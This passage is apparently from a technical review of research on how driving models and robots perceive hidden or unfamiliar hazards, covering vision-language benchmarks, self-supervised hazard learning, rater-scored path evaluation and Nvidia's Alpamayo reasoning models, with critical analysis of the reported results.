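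A vehicle on the road can't calculate these gains, since it would need to know who is hidden. Chahe and colleagues calculated them on nuScenes, the same labelled driving recordings that Christianos and colleagues used. In that earlier work, hidden road users changed the plan in only about 2% of scenes, so it makes sense to select such scenes for training. Chahe and colleagues selected the 1,000 two-second training windows and 250 test windows in which hidden road users changed the plan most. A single hidden road user typically accounted for 60 to 75% of the change.

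PKL measures how much an object affects one particular planner's plan, which is not the same as how dangerous the object is. If the planner tends to ignore cyclists, revealing a hidden cyclist will change its plan very little, so the cyclist will rank low. The planner in this study was trained on ordinary nuScenes drives, and a planner can learn very little from such recordings about slowing down for hidden people.

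### How much did the models learn?

GPT-5 wrote reference answers for the selected scenes. Each answer gives the hidden road user's type and likely action, the evidence for it, the object blocking the view, the direction to watch and a priority. Chahe and colleagues then tested 18 vision-language models on seven items from these answers that have a fixed list of possible values. They fine-tuned (further trained) most of the models on the new data and tested them again.

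| Model | Average accuracy without fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL, 3 billion parameters | 0.233 | 0.478 |
| Qwen2.5-VL, 72 billion | 0.440 | Not fine-tuned |
| InternVL3.5, 1 billion | 0.092 | 0.545 |
| InternVL3.5, 14 billion | 0.374 | 0.594 |
| Gemma-3, 12 billion | 0.267 | 0.589 |

After fine-tuning, a model with 3 billion parameters beat an untuned one 24 times its size. This result is encouraging for use in cars, where a small model is much easier to run. The largest improvement, however, partly reflects the format of the answers. Without fine-tuning, the smallest InternVL model scored zero on six of the seven items, which suggests that it failed to give answers in the required form.

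The improvement seems smaller when the items are considered separately. This table compares the best fine-tuned model with whichever untuned model did best on each item.

| Item | Best untuned model for that item | InternVL3.5-14B after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Type of road user | 0.708 | 0.740 |
| Camera showing the evidence | 0.460 | 0.468 |
| Kind of visual evidence | 0.800 | 0.796 |
| Kind of occlusion | 0.692 | 0.636 |
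| Object in the way | 0.392 | 0.464 |
| Priority | 0.548 | 0.556 |
| Direction to watch | 0.384 | 0.496 |

The comparison favours the untuned models because it picks the best of 18 for each item, and some may have been lucky. No single untuned model was good at every item. Still, fine-tuning seems mainly to have produced one model that handles them all reasonably well. The clearest gain was on the direction to watch, which is probably the most useful item for a planner.

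Some items also have one very common answer. Always giving that answer would score 0.712 for the kind of evidence and 0.548 for priority, and several models' results match these scores exactly. The best fine-tuned model scores 0.556 for priority, which is hardly better than giving the same answer every time without looking at the images.

Selecting training scenes by PKL had a larger effect. A Qwen model with 7 billion parameters reached an average accuracy of 0.405 when trained on randomly selected hidden road users and 0.543 when trained on those selected by PKL. An 8-billion-parameter InternVL model improved from 0.429 to 0.565. But the test scenes were also selected by PKL, so the models trained on random selections were tested on a different kind of road user from the one they had learned to describe. The result shows that training should match the task, but not that PKL selection would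 help in a test that defines importance differently.

### An annotator that knew the answer

GPT-5 was given the type of the hidden road user and a box marking its position, and had to explain what in the images pointed to that road user. An annotator who knows that there is a truck behind a fence can find something that fits, such as a gap in the fence or a worker looking that way. But the same cues may appear at many other fences with nothing behind them. A model trained on such explanations could learn to make specific claims that the images don't justify.

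PotentialRiskQA has a milder version of this problem. Its experts also knew how each clip ended, but they kept only clips in which they thought the hazard could reasonably be inferred from a visible precursor. A good check on both datasets would be to show the early frames to people who don't know the outcome and ask what they expect. If most of them can't guess the hazard, a model shouldn't get credit for naming it.

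*What's Hidden Matters* also defines "hidden" broadly, as any road user with less than 40% of its area in view, so a model might see a third of a truck and only have to recognize it. Partial visibility is one of the four permitted kinds of evidence, and it may well be the most common answer, which accounts for 71% of the test scenes, though the paper doesn't give a breakdown. If so, the test largely measures how well models recognize partly covered objects, which is useful but easier than inferring that a pedestrian is there from another driver's braking.

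Every test scene contains an important hidden road user, so this experiment doesn't measure false alarms on empty blind spots either. Chahe and colleagues suggest using the answers to warn drivers or to adjust a planner's costs, but leave closed-loop tests to future work.

Chahe and colleagues report much shorter delays than Liu and colleagues do, from 47 to 323 milliseconds per sample after fine-tuning. The lowest figures probably reflect many samples processed together, because a single copy of a model is unlikely to read the images and write a full structured answer in a twentieth of a second. Chahe and colleagues still consider delay an obstacle for large models, and suggest running a smaller model two to five times a second alongside the main perception system.

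### Is the problem seeing or reasoning?

When a model misidentifies a hidden hazard, it may have missed something in the images, or it may have seen everything correctly but combined it wrongly. Driving tests seldom separate these causes. *Isolating Perception for Multi-View Planning under Occlusion-Induced Partial Observability* (Nguyen, Kayan and colleagues, 2026) separates them with BW-PO, a test that uses coloured blocks. It is based on Blocksworld, a classic puzzle in which a planner rearranges stacks of blocks by moving one block at a time. Although BW-PO doesn't test driving, it has a definite right answer and lets researchers find the step that failed.

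Each arrangement comes as two photographs, one from the front and one from the side. In one set of puzzles, blocks hide others in a way that makes each photograph misleading on its own. For example, a blue block may seem to rest on a red one when it really rests on a purple block hidden behind the red one. Nguyen and colleagues divided the work in three ways:

- The vision-language model does everything, including planning the moves.
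- The model combines the two photographs into one description, and an ordinary planning program works out the moves.
- The model describes each photograph separately. One program finds the arrangement that best fits both descriptions, and another plans the moves.

| Puzzles and model | Model does everything | Model combines the views | Model only describes each view |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 blocks, misleading views: Gemma-4-31B | 1% | 0% | 97% |
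| 6 blocks, misleading views: Qwen3.5-122B | 0% | 0% | 95% |
| 6 blocks, misleading views: Gemini-3.1-Pro | 73% | 71% | 100% |
| 100 blocks: Gemma-4-31B | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 100 blocks: Qwen3.5-122B | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 100 blocks: Gemini-3.1-Pro | 1% | 3% | 84% |

With six blocks, the models described the views well enough for programs to solve nearly every puzzle, but they failed when they had to combine the views themselves. The two descriptions disagreed on 31% of the block positions, and one of them was always right. Gemma and Qwen picked the right one only 50 to 61% of the time, little better than chance. Gemini did so more than 91% of the time, but each puzzle contains nearly four such disagreements on average. At 92% accuracy, the chance of getting them all right is about 73%, close to Gemini's success rate.

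With 100 blocks, the open models failed for a different reason. Gemma's descriptions were usually right about the blocks they included, but they covered fewer than 10% of the correct positions, and no program can recover blocks that are left out. Gemini's descriptions covered almost 99%. Photographs with more blocks also show each one in less detail, so the drop may be due as much to image resolution as to the number of blocks.

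So the bottleneck depends on both the scene and the model. The six-block failure resembles the most common fault in PR-Reasoner's answers, where the model could often describe the scene but connected the wrong vehicle, position or action. The causes may differ, because judging a car's motion from video is much harder than locating a block in a still photograph. Liu and colleagues also used models with at most 8 billion parameters, and Gemini's results suggest much more capable models may be better at combining evidence.

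BW-PO leaves out the hardest part of the driving problem, which is that a hazard, such as a child behind a van, may not appear in any image. In BW-PO's misleading puzzles, at least one photograph shows where each block is.

An earlier test, Pothiraj, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues' *CAPTURE* (2025), did require models to infer things that were completely hidden. Models saw objects in a regular pattern, such as cans in rows, with a black box covering some of them, and had to give the total number. GPT-4o, the best of the four models tested, had an average error of 14.75%. The error fell to 9.2% when the researchers gave it the positions of the visible objects as text, and to 2.9% when they added the positions of the hidden ones. GPT-4o therefore had trouble both with seeing the visible objects and with inferring the hidden ones. People had an error of 3.8% on a sample of the same images, without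 any help. These models are now old, so we can't infer much about current ones from the size of the gap. But giving driving models perfect information about what is visible would be a good way to test them too.

### Checking the evidence before making a claim

If models are poor at combining evidence, a program could do more of that work on the road as well. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) try this in *Beyond Retrieval Relevance*, a follow-up to PR-Reasoner by some of the same researchers. They wrote 177 logical rules about driving, 39 of which identify particular risks. The ego vehicle's perception system supplies facts, such as each vehicle's position and acceleration. A program then applies a rule only if the facts satisfy all its conditions, and passes the conclusions to a vision-language model, whose output guides the planner.

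One rule is that when a vehicle brakes for no visible reason, someone unseen may be crossing in front of it. The program has to check for an ordinary explanation before concluding this. This check is a crude version of the likelihood ratio in Bayes' rule.

The researchers compared this method with two systems that look up rules resembling the current scene and leave the model to decide which ones apply. At most 13% of the risk rules these systems retrieved were ones the program had found to apply. In one example, a car braked for a pedestrian the front camera couldn't see. A lookup system detected the crossing and retrieved a rule about a pedestrian lying in the road. The model then recommended gentle braking, but it recommended hard braking when given the checked rule.

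In an open-loop test on 387 difficult scenes, the overall planning score was 64.18 with the checked rules, 62.88 with the best lookup system, and 61.55 with no risk information. The score for avoiding at-fault collisions was 90.29 with the checked rules and 87.53 with the best lookup system, a difference equivalent to about 11 scenes. The paper gives no uncertainty range and doesn't count false claims in the model's text.

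The method also has the old problem of limited coverage, because its rules describe only 27 types of risk. It depends heavily on perception as well. The rule about unexplained braking applies when the system finds no visible reason for a car to brake, so if the cameras miss a traffic light, the system could treat every car that stops there as evidence of a hidden pedestrian.

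## Robots that learn a hazard from their own experience

Rules and vision-language models describe what is dangerous in general, but some hazards depend on the robot. A wet floor matters to a wheeled robot but not to a drone. *Self-Supervised Online Robot-Agnostic Traversability Estimation for Open-World Environments* (Hindel, Bultmann and colleagues, 2026) reports on driving two robots through a forest. The wheeled Husky crossed low branches easily, but the four-legged Spot got its legs stuck.

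Nobody can list every such case for every robot beforehand, so several research groups let the robot encounter a hazard and use the experience to recognize the same kind of hazard from a distance next time.

### Bumps that label earlier images

The idea of robots learning hazards from their own experience is about twenty years old. A robot can measure bumps and wheel slip only on the ground beneath it, but its camera or laser recorded that ground a few seconds earlier. Software can attach the measurements to the earlier recording as labels, so nobody has to annotate it by hand. With enough labeled recordings, a model learns to predict bumps and wheel slip from the appearance of the ground ahead. Engineers call this self-supervised learning.

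*A Self-Supervised Terrain Roughness Estimator for Off-Road Autonomous Driving* (Stavens and Thrun, 2012; first presented in 2006) used the shocks a vehicle recorded to label its earlier laser readings, so that it could slow down before rough ground. *Learning to Predict Slip for Ground Robots* (Angelova, Matthies and colleagues) similarly used wheel slip to label earlier stereo images. A later version, *Learning and prediction of slip from visual information* (2007), predicted slip on soil, sand, gravel and woodchips with an error of about 20%. The method was intended for Mars rovers, and *Learning to Drive on Mars* (2026) now applies this kind of learning to real rover data from hundreds of Martian days.

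Newer systems need much less driving because they start with vision networks already trained on huge image collections. *SALON* (Sivaprakasam, Triest and colleagues, 2024) tested one on an all-terrain vehicle that measured roughness with its motion sensors and suspension. Before the vehicle had driven on grass, the system overestimated how rough it would be, but within ten seconds of driving on grass, it could tell smooth grass from rough vegetation.

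Over five laps of an outdoor course, the safety driver intervened three times with a cautious setting and four times with a faster one. Three simpler systems needed 19 to 23 interventions. A system trained beforehand on far more data also needed four, and it drove faster on average.

### From a drift to a stored hazard

Ravie, Jong and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Fool Me Twice*, extend the idea from ground to objects, including objects that the robot never touches, such as a fan that blows a drone off course. Their method has six steps:

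1. The robot follows a calibration route where nothing disturbs it. This shows how large its normal errors are and sets a threshold for trouble.
2. During its task, the robot monitors a signal such as the distance between its planned and actual positions. When the signal passes the threshold, the robot saves its images, depth readings and positions until the disturbance ends.
3. Software turns the record into a short account, for example that the robot meant to go straight but drifted left at a certain rate. A vision-language model receives the account with an image and names the objects that could have caused the drift. It can also answer that the cause is unclear.
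4. A second network, which describes words and parts of images in the same numerical form, finds the pixels that best match the named object. It averages their descriptions and stores the result in a "danger library".
5. The software estimates how strongly the object disturbs the robot at each position around it, and stores that too.
6. From then on, the robot compares new images with the library. When something matches, it adds the stored disturbance to its three-dimensional map, and the planner treats the disturbance as a cost.

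The slow vision-language model runs only after trouble has occurred. Recognizing the hazard again takes a fast comparison of numbers, which avoids much of the delay that limits such models on the road.

For step 5, the software divides the object into small cubes and adds up their effects:

disturbance = A × sum over cubes of exp(−½ × (h²/ℓ₁² + z²/ℓ₂²)) + b

Here h and z are the horizontal and vertical distances from a cube, ℓ₁ and ℓ₂ set how far the effect spreads, A sets its strength, and b is the background error. In an invented example with a single cube, A is 0.5 metres, ℓ₁ is 1 metre and b is 0.05 metres. The predicted drift at the cube's height is then 0.35 metres at a distance of one metre and 0.12 metres at two.

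A larger fan fills more cubes, so the formula predicts a stronger disturbance without the robot having to learn anything new. But the formula gives the same result in every horizontal direction, while a fan blows mostly one way. The robot may therefore avoid calm air behind the fan.

The method also estimates its own uncertainty. It assumes the spread is known for each kind of object and treats only the strength and background error as uncertain, so a few measurements are enough to fit it.

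### Naming every danger in advance

The alternative is to ask a vision-language model what could go wrong before anything does. Oh, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Language as Cost*, have GPT-4o list the possible hazards in the robot's view, such as a closed door that might open. A smaller model gives each an "anxiety score" from 1 to 3. Another network finds the objects in the image, and depth readings place them on a map. Each object then raises the cost of the space around it:

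cost = (score / 3) × exp(−½ × distance² / σ²)

The spread, σ, is larger for higher scores. With a score of 2 and a σ of 1 metre, the cost is 0.67 at the object, 0.40 one metre away and 0.09 two metres away. A solid obstacle has a cost of 1. The language models take about four seconds per cycle. Between answers, the robot keeps locating the objects on the latest list.

Oh and colleagues tested the system on a simulated four-legged robot, ten times in each of three scenarios. They compared it with a map of visible obstacles and with E2Map, an earlier system that raises the penalty for travelling through a place after a collision there.

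| Runs without a collision | New danger sign | Door that opens suddenly | Chair pushed back by its occupant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible obstacles only | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| E2Map | 9 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| *Language as Cost* | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

E2Map failed once in each scenario because it had to experience the hazard first. Foresight therefore prevented one collision per hazard in this test. But every scenario contained a real danger, so the test couldn't measure how often the robot would avoid harmless objects. Oh and colleagues acknowledge that journeys may take slightly longer when there is no hazard. Their real-world test only built maps from recorded data, and no robot navigated with them.

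Ravie and colleagues object that a model queried in advance has no information about how a particular robot interacts with its surroundings, so the robot detours around things that only look dangerous. In their comparison, querying the model every four seconds produced 30 to 40 possible hazards in a 40-second episode where the disturbance had a single cause. When they queried it after the disturbance instead, the best model named 1.6 objects on average, with a reported precision of 85.7%. The comparison is somewhat biased against the advance list, because an object can be dangerous without having caused that particular disturbance.

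*Probing Collision Grounding in Vision-Language Models for Safe Human-Robot Collaboration* (2026) also supports the objection. The models in the study described walls and furniture but failed to connect them to the position of the robot's body, and they raised false alarms about people who were merely close. The same weakness could undermine an explanation made after the event, although the model would then have the record of the robot's drift as additional evidence.

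### Fans in a warehouse and bedsheets in a corridor

*Don't Fool Me Twice* tested its method in a simulated warehouse and a real corridor, although its full title refers to adaptation "in the wild". In the warehouse, a drone had to fly down an aisle where two or three fans, vents or windows pushed it off course.

Ravie and colleagues compared their method with a planner that only avoids solid obstacles and with two systems that list hazards in advance, as *Language as Cost* does. They also tested versions of their own method that keep a fixed distance from known hazards. The last three columns cover only successful runs.

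| Method | Survived | Arrival time | Path length | Total disturbance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solid obstacles only | 40.9% | 30.2 s | 31.7 m | 10.3 m |
| Advance list, graded costs | 59.1% | 31.4 s | 34.0 m | 8.0 m |
| Advance list, no-go spheres | 54.5% | 31.5 s | 33.4 m | 10.2 m |
| Learned hazards, 1.5 m distance | 68.2% | 33.2 s | 36.4 m | 12.9 m |
| Learned hazards, 2.5 m distance | 72.7% | 33.9 s | 33.2 m | 7.4 m |
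| Full method | 81.8% | 31.0 s | 29.3 m | 2.9 m |

The paper reports 25 trials, but its survival rates are consistent with 22 trials, with 18 survivals for the full method and 13 for the better advance list. That five-run difference could be due to chance. The paper also claims that the full method cut total disturbance more than threefold compared with the next best method, but the figures of 2.9 and 7.4 metres give a factor of about 2.6.

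The evidence on needless detours is mixed. With the full method, the drone flew paths 14% shorter than with an advance list of hazards and graded costs, but it arrived only 0.4 seconds sooner. Only the combination of learning from experience and graded costs shortened the paths. Learning from experience didn't clearly shorten them when the drone kept a fixed distance from hazards, and graded costs didn't shorten them when the hazards came from an advance list.

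The corridor test used a wheeled robot that tracks its position partly by following visual details from one image to the next. Plain bedsheets near the turns gave it too few details to follow. The method used the robot's uncertainty about its position as the signal of trouble. Across 40 successful trials, the robot spent an average of 3.7 seconds with poor tracking under the new method and 8.3 seconds under an ordinary planner, though both times varied widely between trials. The team also used pocket torches to disrupt the depth camera, but gives no separate figures for that test.

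An advance list might miss the bedsheet, which is dangerous only because of how this robot keeps track of its position. A list can also be too cautious. The no-go spheres, with radii of 0.75 to 2.5 metres, completely blocked the 2.5-metre-wide corridor. Engineers could have shrunk the spheres, but Ravie and colleagues argue that tuning them for each site would defeat the purpose.

### Hazards that allow no first mistake

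Learning from experience is practical only if encountering the hazard doesn't destroy the robot or hurt anyone. *Situationally-Aware Dynamics Learning* (2025) describes a field test that the researchers had to stop because a robot using a baseline model repeatedly turned over and rolled downhill.

Sivaprakasam and colleagues acknowledge that their vehicle "can only learn about what it can physically drive on". It can't safely learn about trees by driving into one, so a person clicks on one tree in an image, and the system permanently assigns a very high penalty to that appearance. This is enough for it to avoid other trees. The system also treats anything too unlike familiar terrain as impassable. Even so, the safety driver had to intervene twice in the first lap at each setting.

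Some hazards appear first in a mild form that a robot can learn from, but others, such as the edge of a loading dock, do not. A fan's push weakens with distance, so a drone can learn from a small drift before it gets close enough to crash. Sivaprakasam and colleagues apply a similar principle to speed, raising the limit gradually while the ride's roughness stays below a set maximum.

The better approach therefore depends on how much harm the first mistake would do, just as the decision to slow for a parked van depends on the harm of hitting a pedestrian. Frequent needless detours aren't worth making to avoid a slight drift, but they are worth making to avoid destroying a drone or injuring someone. Oh and colleagues suggest combining the approaches by starting with an estimate from the list and correcting it with experience.

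### How far one lesson should spread

A drone that has drifted near one fan should fly cautiously near other fans, but not near every round metal object. The designers control this by setting how similar two objects must look to count as the same hazard.

Hindel and colleagues had to choose a similarity threshold when they spread a score from the ground under the robot to similar-looking ground elsewhere in the image. A threshold of 0.95 worked well, while 0.85 merged different terrains and anything below 0.7 merged the ground with the background. Ravie and colleagues also use a threshold, but they don't describe any test with harmless lookalikes. A switched-off fan would be a good lookalike to test.

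What one robot learns may also be wrong for another. *FLINT* (2026) gives the example of a robot that labels brush passable because it can crush it, which is false for a smaller robot. When Hindel and colleagues ran Spot with a model trained only on Husky's experience, its routes took 20% and 34% more effort in two of the test areas than with its own model. Husky did about as well with Spot's model as with its own in two of three areas. In the forest, further training on the new robot's data corrected the preferences that differed.

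The danger a hazard poses can also depend on the robot's speed. *Learning When to Jump for Off-road Navigation* (2026) points out that most terrain maps give each place a single difficulty score, so they may mark a ditch as impassable even though a vehicle could jump it at the right speed. The disturbance formula in *Don't Fool Me Twice* has the same limit, because it depends on the robot's position but not its speed.

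### When appearance misleads

*Learning Robotic Navigation from Experience* (2022) notes that a system that considers only shape can mistake tall grass for an obstacle, although a robot can drive through it. But *Self-Reflective Terrain-Aware Robot Adaptation for Consistent Off-Road Ground Navigation* (2021) shows tall grass with rocks hidden in it, so a robot that has crossed one patch safely could be too confident at the next.

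Bricarello, Soares and colleagues (2026), in *Experience-Driven Continual Learning of Terrain Traversability for Quadruped Robots*, measured how well the outcome of a footstep can be predicted from the ground's appearance. Their four-legged robot walked on a laboratory floor, foam, artificial grass and rubber. A network used images taken before each footstep to predict five outcomes, including how far the foot would slip and how much energy the step would take. Its predictions explained 41% of the variation in slip and between 31% and 59% of the variation in the other outcomes, even though its training data included all these surfaces. The system lowers its score for ground where its predictions are uncertain, which helps only if it detects the uncertainty.

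Learning from new experience can also degrade what a robot learned earlier. Bricarello and colleagues accept an update only if it improves predictions for recent footsteps without making those for older ones noticeably worse. On one recorded sequence of new surfaces, this check limited the rise in error on the original floor to 0.80%, compared with 0.92% without it.

Another weakness of *Don't Fool Me Twice* is that it has to identify the cause of the trouble. If the vision-language model identifies a shelf as the source of a draught that came from a vent, the drone will avoid shelves and continue to fly past vents. Ravie and colleagues acknowledge that the cause usually has to be visible and that using one answer per encounter is unreliable in cluttered scenes. They propose collecting evidence over several encounters.

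Uneventful flights would be useful evidence too, since a shelf the drone has passed a hundred times without drifting is unlikely to be the cause. But a drone that already avoids shelves rarely flies past them, so a false entry in the library could last a long time. A missing entry is easier to correct, because the drone will probably drift again the next time it passes the vent.

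## Driving models tested on unfamiliar scenes

A car on its first flooded street, or its first street full of rickshaws, has to rely on what its models learned elsewhere. Researchers have studied how well this works by testing models on roads from another country and by searching millions of miles of driving recordings for the rarest scenes.

### Hazards on Bangladeshi roads

Al Maruf, Islam and colleagues (2026) tested three vision-language models on 500 photographs of roads in Bangladesh in *BD-HazardVLM*. They selected a varied set of photographs from two public collections. The scenes include rickshaws, informal crossings, roadside markets, waterlogged streets and buses that block the view.

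Four students labelled the main hazard in each photograph, its severity, the right defensive actions, and whether the hazard was immediate or latent. An immediate hazard threatens a collision now, while a latent one calls for caution before it becomes a threat. A latent hazard can be partly visible, such as a pedestrian partly hidden by a vehicle. The students found a latent hazard in 404 scenes, an immediate one in 41, and no major hazard in the other 55.

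None of the models had any extra training for the task. The last column shows the score for giving the commonest answer every time.

| Share correct | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | InternVL3-8B | MiniCPM-V-4.6 | Same answer every time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main hazard | 38.2% | 35.0% | 27.6% | 41.0% ("rickshaw or easybike") |
| Timing | 9.2% | 12.4% | 1.6% | 80.8% ("latent") |
| Exact set of actions | 1.6% | 0.4% | 1.0% | – |
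| At least one right action | 66.6% | 70.6% | 73.2% | – |

When the models misidentified the main hazard, they most often picked the most conspicuous vehicle. Qwen answered "rickshaw or easybike" (an easybike is a battery-powered three-wheeler) in 426 scenes, although it was the right answer in only 205. The models often recommended slowing down or preparing to brake, but struggled to give more specific advice, such as watching the area behind a bus.

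The very low timing scores partly reflect the answer format. MiniCPM answered "both immediate and latent" for 283 scenes, an option the students never used. Counting that answer as correct could raise its score to as much as 58%. The right answer can also depend on how fast everyone is moving, which a photograph doesn't show.

The models' errors in rating severity are harder to excuse. InternVL had the best overall severity score, 61.2%, but rated none of the 58 high-severity scenes as high. Qwen rated 3 of them correctly and MiniCPM 13. In one scene, a pedestrian was in immediate danger, but all three models focused on a rickshaw and rated the severity as medium.

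The 55 scenes without a major hazard can be used to check for false alarms, but PotentialRiskQA cannot. MiniCPM never answered that a scene had no risk. When asked whether a hazard was present, the models scored between 88.0% and 89.2%, while always answering "yes" would score 89.0%.

However, the benchmark doesn't show that unfamiliar roads caused these errors, because Al Maruf and colleagues included no comparable photographs of roads likely to be common in the models' training data. The models might do just as badly on streets in California. It is also unclear how unfamiliar the photographs were, since both collections were already public and the models could have been trained on them.

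Measuring a drop in performance would require a second set of photographs from, say, American roads, with the same labels and a similar mix of hazards. Knowing how often people agree on the answers would also help. Only one student labelled each photograph at first, and the two who then reviewed all 500 had labelled half of them.

### Finding the rarest 0.03% of driving

Xu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *WOD-E2E*, looked for rare scenes in Waymo's recordings. Their dataset has 4,021 20-second clips, each filmed by eight cameras. The paper gives the total length as about 12 hours, but that many clips would last about 22 hours.

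To find the clips, software first searched the recordings for ten kinds of scene, including roadworks, vehicles cutting in, cyclists losing control, and animals or debris on the road. It mostly applied rules to the recordings' automatic labels, which cover the road layout and the movements of other road users. Google's Gemini model searched for other unusual scenes. People then reviewed the results and kept about 30%.

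In a trial on 6.39 million miles of driving, the software selected 6,888 miles. Human review would have kept about 2,070 of them, or 0.03% of all the miles driven. At that rate, someone who drives 10,000 miles a year would cover about three such miles each year. These scenes are scarce in most datasets, but an experienced driver will have met many of them.

The search also favours hazards that Waymo's software can already label, because a rule that depends on detecting an object can't find scenes where the software missed it. The Gemini search and some manual selection should reduce this bias, but probably don't remove it.

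A rare scene isn't necessarily out of distribution. Xu and colleagues released 2,037 of the clips for training, so a model can be trained on the same kinds of scene before the test. Some cities appear only in the test clips, and clips from those cities are a better test of how well a model handles unfamiliar places.

### Why people rated the paths

Most open-loop tests measure how far a planned path is from the one the recorded driver took. This works poorly in an emergency, where there may be several good responses. If a scooter falls over in front of the car, the recorded driver might swerve while the model brakes in its lane. Both could be safe, but the model would score badly because its path is far from the driver's.

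Scores based on predicted collisions require the position of every obstacle, which is hard to define for a flock of birds. They also usually penalize leaving the road, even when that is the safest choice.

Xu and colleagues therefore asked trained raters to judge possible paths. The raters first found the moment when the critical event became visible. A motion-prediction model generated up to 64 paths from that point, and software narrowed them to about a dozen. The raters then picked three, including at least one good one, and scored each out of 10. They took off two points for each problem with safety, legality or reaction time, and one for needless braking or inefficiency.

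A new model's path gets the full rating of a rated path if it stays close enough to it. Beyond that, the score falls quickly:

score = rating × 0.1^(e − 1)

Here e is the distance from the rated path divided by the permitted distance, and the formula applies only when e is above 1. The calculation is done separately for distance along the road and to the side, and the worse result counts. For a car that starts at 40 km/h or more, the permitted distance is 4 metres along the road and 1 metre to the side after three seconds, and 7.2 and 1.8 metres after five seconds.

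Suppose the best path has a rating of 10, and after three seconds the model's car is 5 metres behind where that path would put it. Then e is 1.25 and the score is 5.6. If the car is back within the permitted distance at five seconds, it scores 10 for that point, and the average is 7.8. The final score can't be lower than 4, so even a path that hits a pedestrian gets at least that.

The permitted distances are large even where stopping distance matters. At 17 mph, the speed of the robotaxi in Santa Monica, a path can be 3.3 metres too long after three seconds and still get full marks. A car that stops a metre short of a child could therefore get the same score as one that continues two metres further.

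### The scores so far

The table shows the results that Xu and colleagues describe in detail, along with one from *Qwen-Drive-1.0* (2026).

| Model | Approach | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Poutine | Vision-language model with written reasoning | 7.986 |
| Qwen-Drive-1.0 | Vision-language model with a separate planning network | 7.91 |
| UniPlan | Diffusion model | 7.779 |
| HMVLM | Vision-language model with written reasoning | 7.736 |
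| DiffusionLTF | Diffusion model | 7.717 |
| AutoVLA | Vision-language model with written reasoning | 7.556 |
| Swin-Trajectory | Small image network | 7.543 |

The scores of the three models that use written reasoning are spread across almost the whole range, so written reasoning doesn't clearly separate the good models from the rest. The training goal may matter more. In reinforcement learning, Poutine's developers used the raters' score as the reward, while AutoVLA's developers used distance from the recorded path. Xu and colleagues think this difference explains much of Poutine's larger improvement from that training. But because Poutine was trained on the same measure that this test uses, its lead may overstate how much better it would drive.

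The human ratings add information beyond distance error. Across 19 submissions, models with smaller distance errors tended to have only slightly better ratings. One model, WayNet, had among the smallest distance errors but a much lower rating than most.

WOD-E2E doesn't test whether models anticipate hidden hazards, though, because the raters chose a moment when the event was already visible and the recorded car had begun to respond. The models receive the car's movements over the previous four seconds, which may reveal that it has started to brake or swerve. The test is also open-loop, because Xu and colleagues found realistic sensor simulation too expensive.

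### Does explaining a decision improve it?

Nvidia has made the most detailed case that written reasoning helps driving models handle rare scenes. Its model in *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) takes camera images, writes a short explanation of what the car should do and why, and then plans the car's path for the next six seconds.

The researchers trained it on 700,000 clips with such explanations. Each explanation has to link a specific driving decision to evidence that was visible beforehand. Older datasets often contained vague advice to be careful, or explanations that relied on events later in the clip.

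The open-loop results compare three versions of a model with 500 million parameters. Each version proposed six paths, and the table gives the average distance between the recorded path and the closest of the six.

| What the model learned to produce | Ordinary scenes | Difficult scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Paths only | 0.834 m | 0.994 m |
| Paths and short action labels | 0.821 m | 0.928 m |
| Paths and explanations | 0.794 m | 0.868 m |

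Explanations reduced the error by about 5% in ordinary scenes and by nearly 13% in difficult ones, which fits the claim that reasoning helps most where experience is limited. But in the difficult scenes, action labels without reasons produced about half of the improvement. Scoring only the best of six predicted paths is also lenient, because a car can follow only one. In a separate test of the path the model ranked most likely, the average error was about 2 metres.

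The closed-loop evidence is weaker. Nvidia's researchers ran the model in 75 difficult simulated scenes, each lasting 20 seconds.

| Result | Paths only | Alpamayo-R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Left the road | 17 ± 3% | 11 ± 2% |
| Came too close to another road user | 4 ± 3% | 3 ± 2% |
| Distance between incidents, ignoring close encounters that weren't the car's fault | 0.86 ± 0.11 km | 0.87 ± 0.18 km |

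The model left the road less often, and the difference is large enough to take seriously. The reported 25% reduction in close encounters is only a fall from 4% to 3%, or about one scene out of 75. The distance between incidents barely changed once the researchers excluded encounters that other road users caused.

The simulation also limits what the model can show. Other road users follow their recorded paths and don't react to the car. The researchers left out any incident that happened after the car had moved more than 4 metres from its recorded path, because the simulated images might be unreliable there. A sudden stop or a wide swerve could easily take the car that far, and either may be the right response to a rare hazard.

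Nvidia also drove a test car with the model on city streets and reports that nobody had to intervene. The test shows that the model can run in a car, but Nvidia gives no mileage, so it provides little evidence of how safely the model handles rare events.

### When the reasons and the driving disagree

A model can write a sensible explanation and then drive differently. Nvidia's researchers compared the action described in each explanation with the path that followed and found that the two matched 62% of the time before reinforcement learning.

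Rewarding only the quality of the explanations raised their average grade from 3.1 to 4.5 out of 5, but their agreement with the path fell to 53% and the paths became slightly less accurate. Also rewarding agreement raised it to 85%. A further reward for safety cut close encounters from 6.2% to 3.7%, with little effect on the quality of the explanations.

*VLADriveBench* (2026) tests more directly whether a model's explanation affects its driving. It replaces the explanation, keeps the images the same, and checks whether the path changes. If the car still drives on after the explanation is changed to "stop for the pedestrian", the text has little influence on the driving. Alpamayo 1.5, a later version with the same architecture, had extra reinforcement learning to make its reasoning and actions consistent.

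The newer models are also much larger. Alpamayo 1, released in January 2026, has 10 billion parameters. According to IT-Online's *Nvidia’s Alpamayo family accelerates reasoning-based autonomous vehicle development* (2026), it is meant to train smaller models rather than run in a car. Alpamayo 2 Super has 32 billion parameters and can use cameras all around the car. Verdict's *Nvidia rolls out 32bn-parameter Alpamayo 2 Super for robotaxis* reports Nvidia's claim that the larger size helps in unusual situations, but gives no test results.

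Good results for the large model don't show how a car will drive when it runs a smaller model trained to imitate the large one. The smaller model may copy the large model's behaviour well in common scenes but less well in rare ones, which contribute few training examples. Developers need to test the smaller model separately.

### Detecting that a scene is unfamiliar

Another approach accepts that the driving model will sometimes be out of its depth and tries to detect when. An out-of-distribution detector has three parts:

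- A score for how unfamiliar the scene is. A common method turns each image into a list of numbers that describes its content, then measures the distance to the most similar training images.
- A threshold. Engineers run the detector on familiar scenes that weren't used to build it, and choose a value that few of them exceed.
- A fallback action, such as slowing down, leaving a larger gap, pulling over or asking a remote operator for help.

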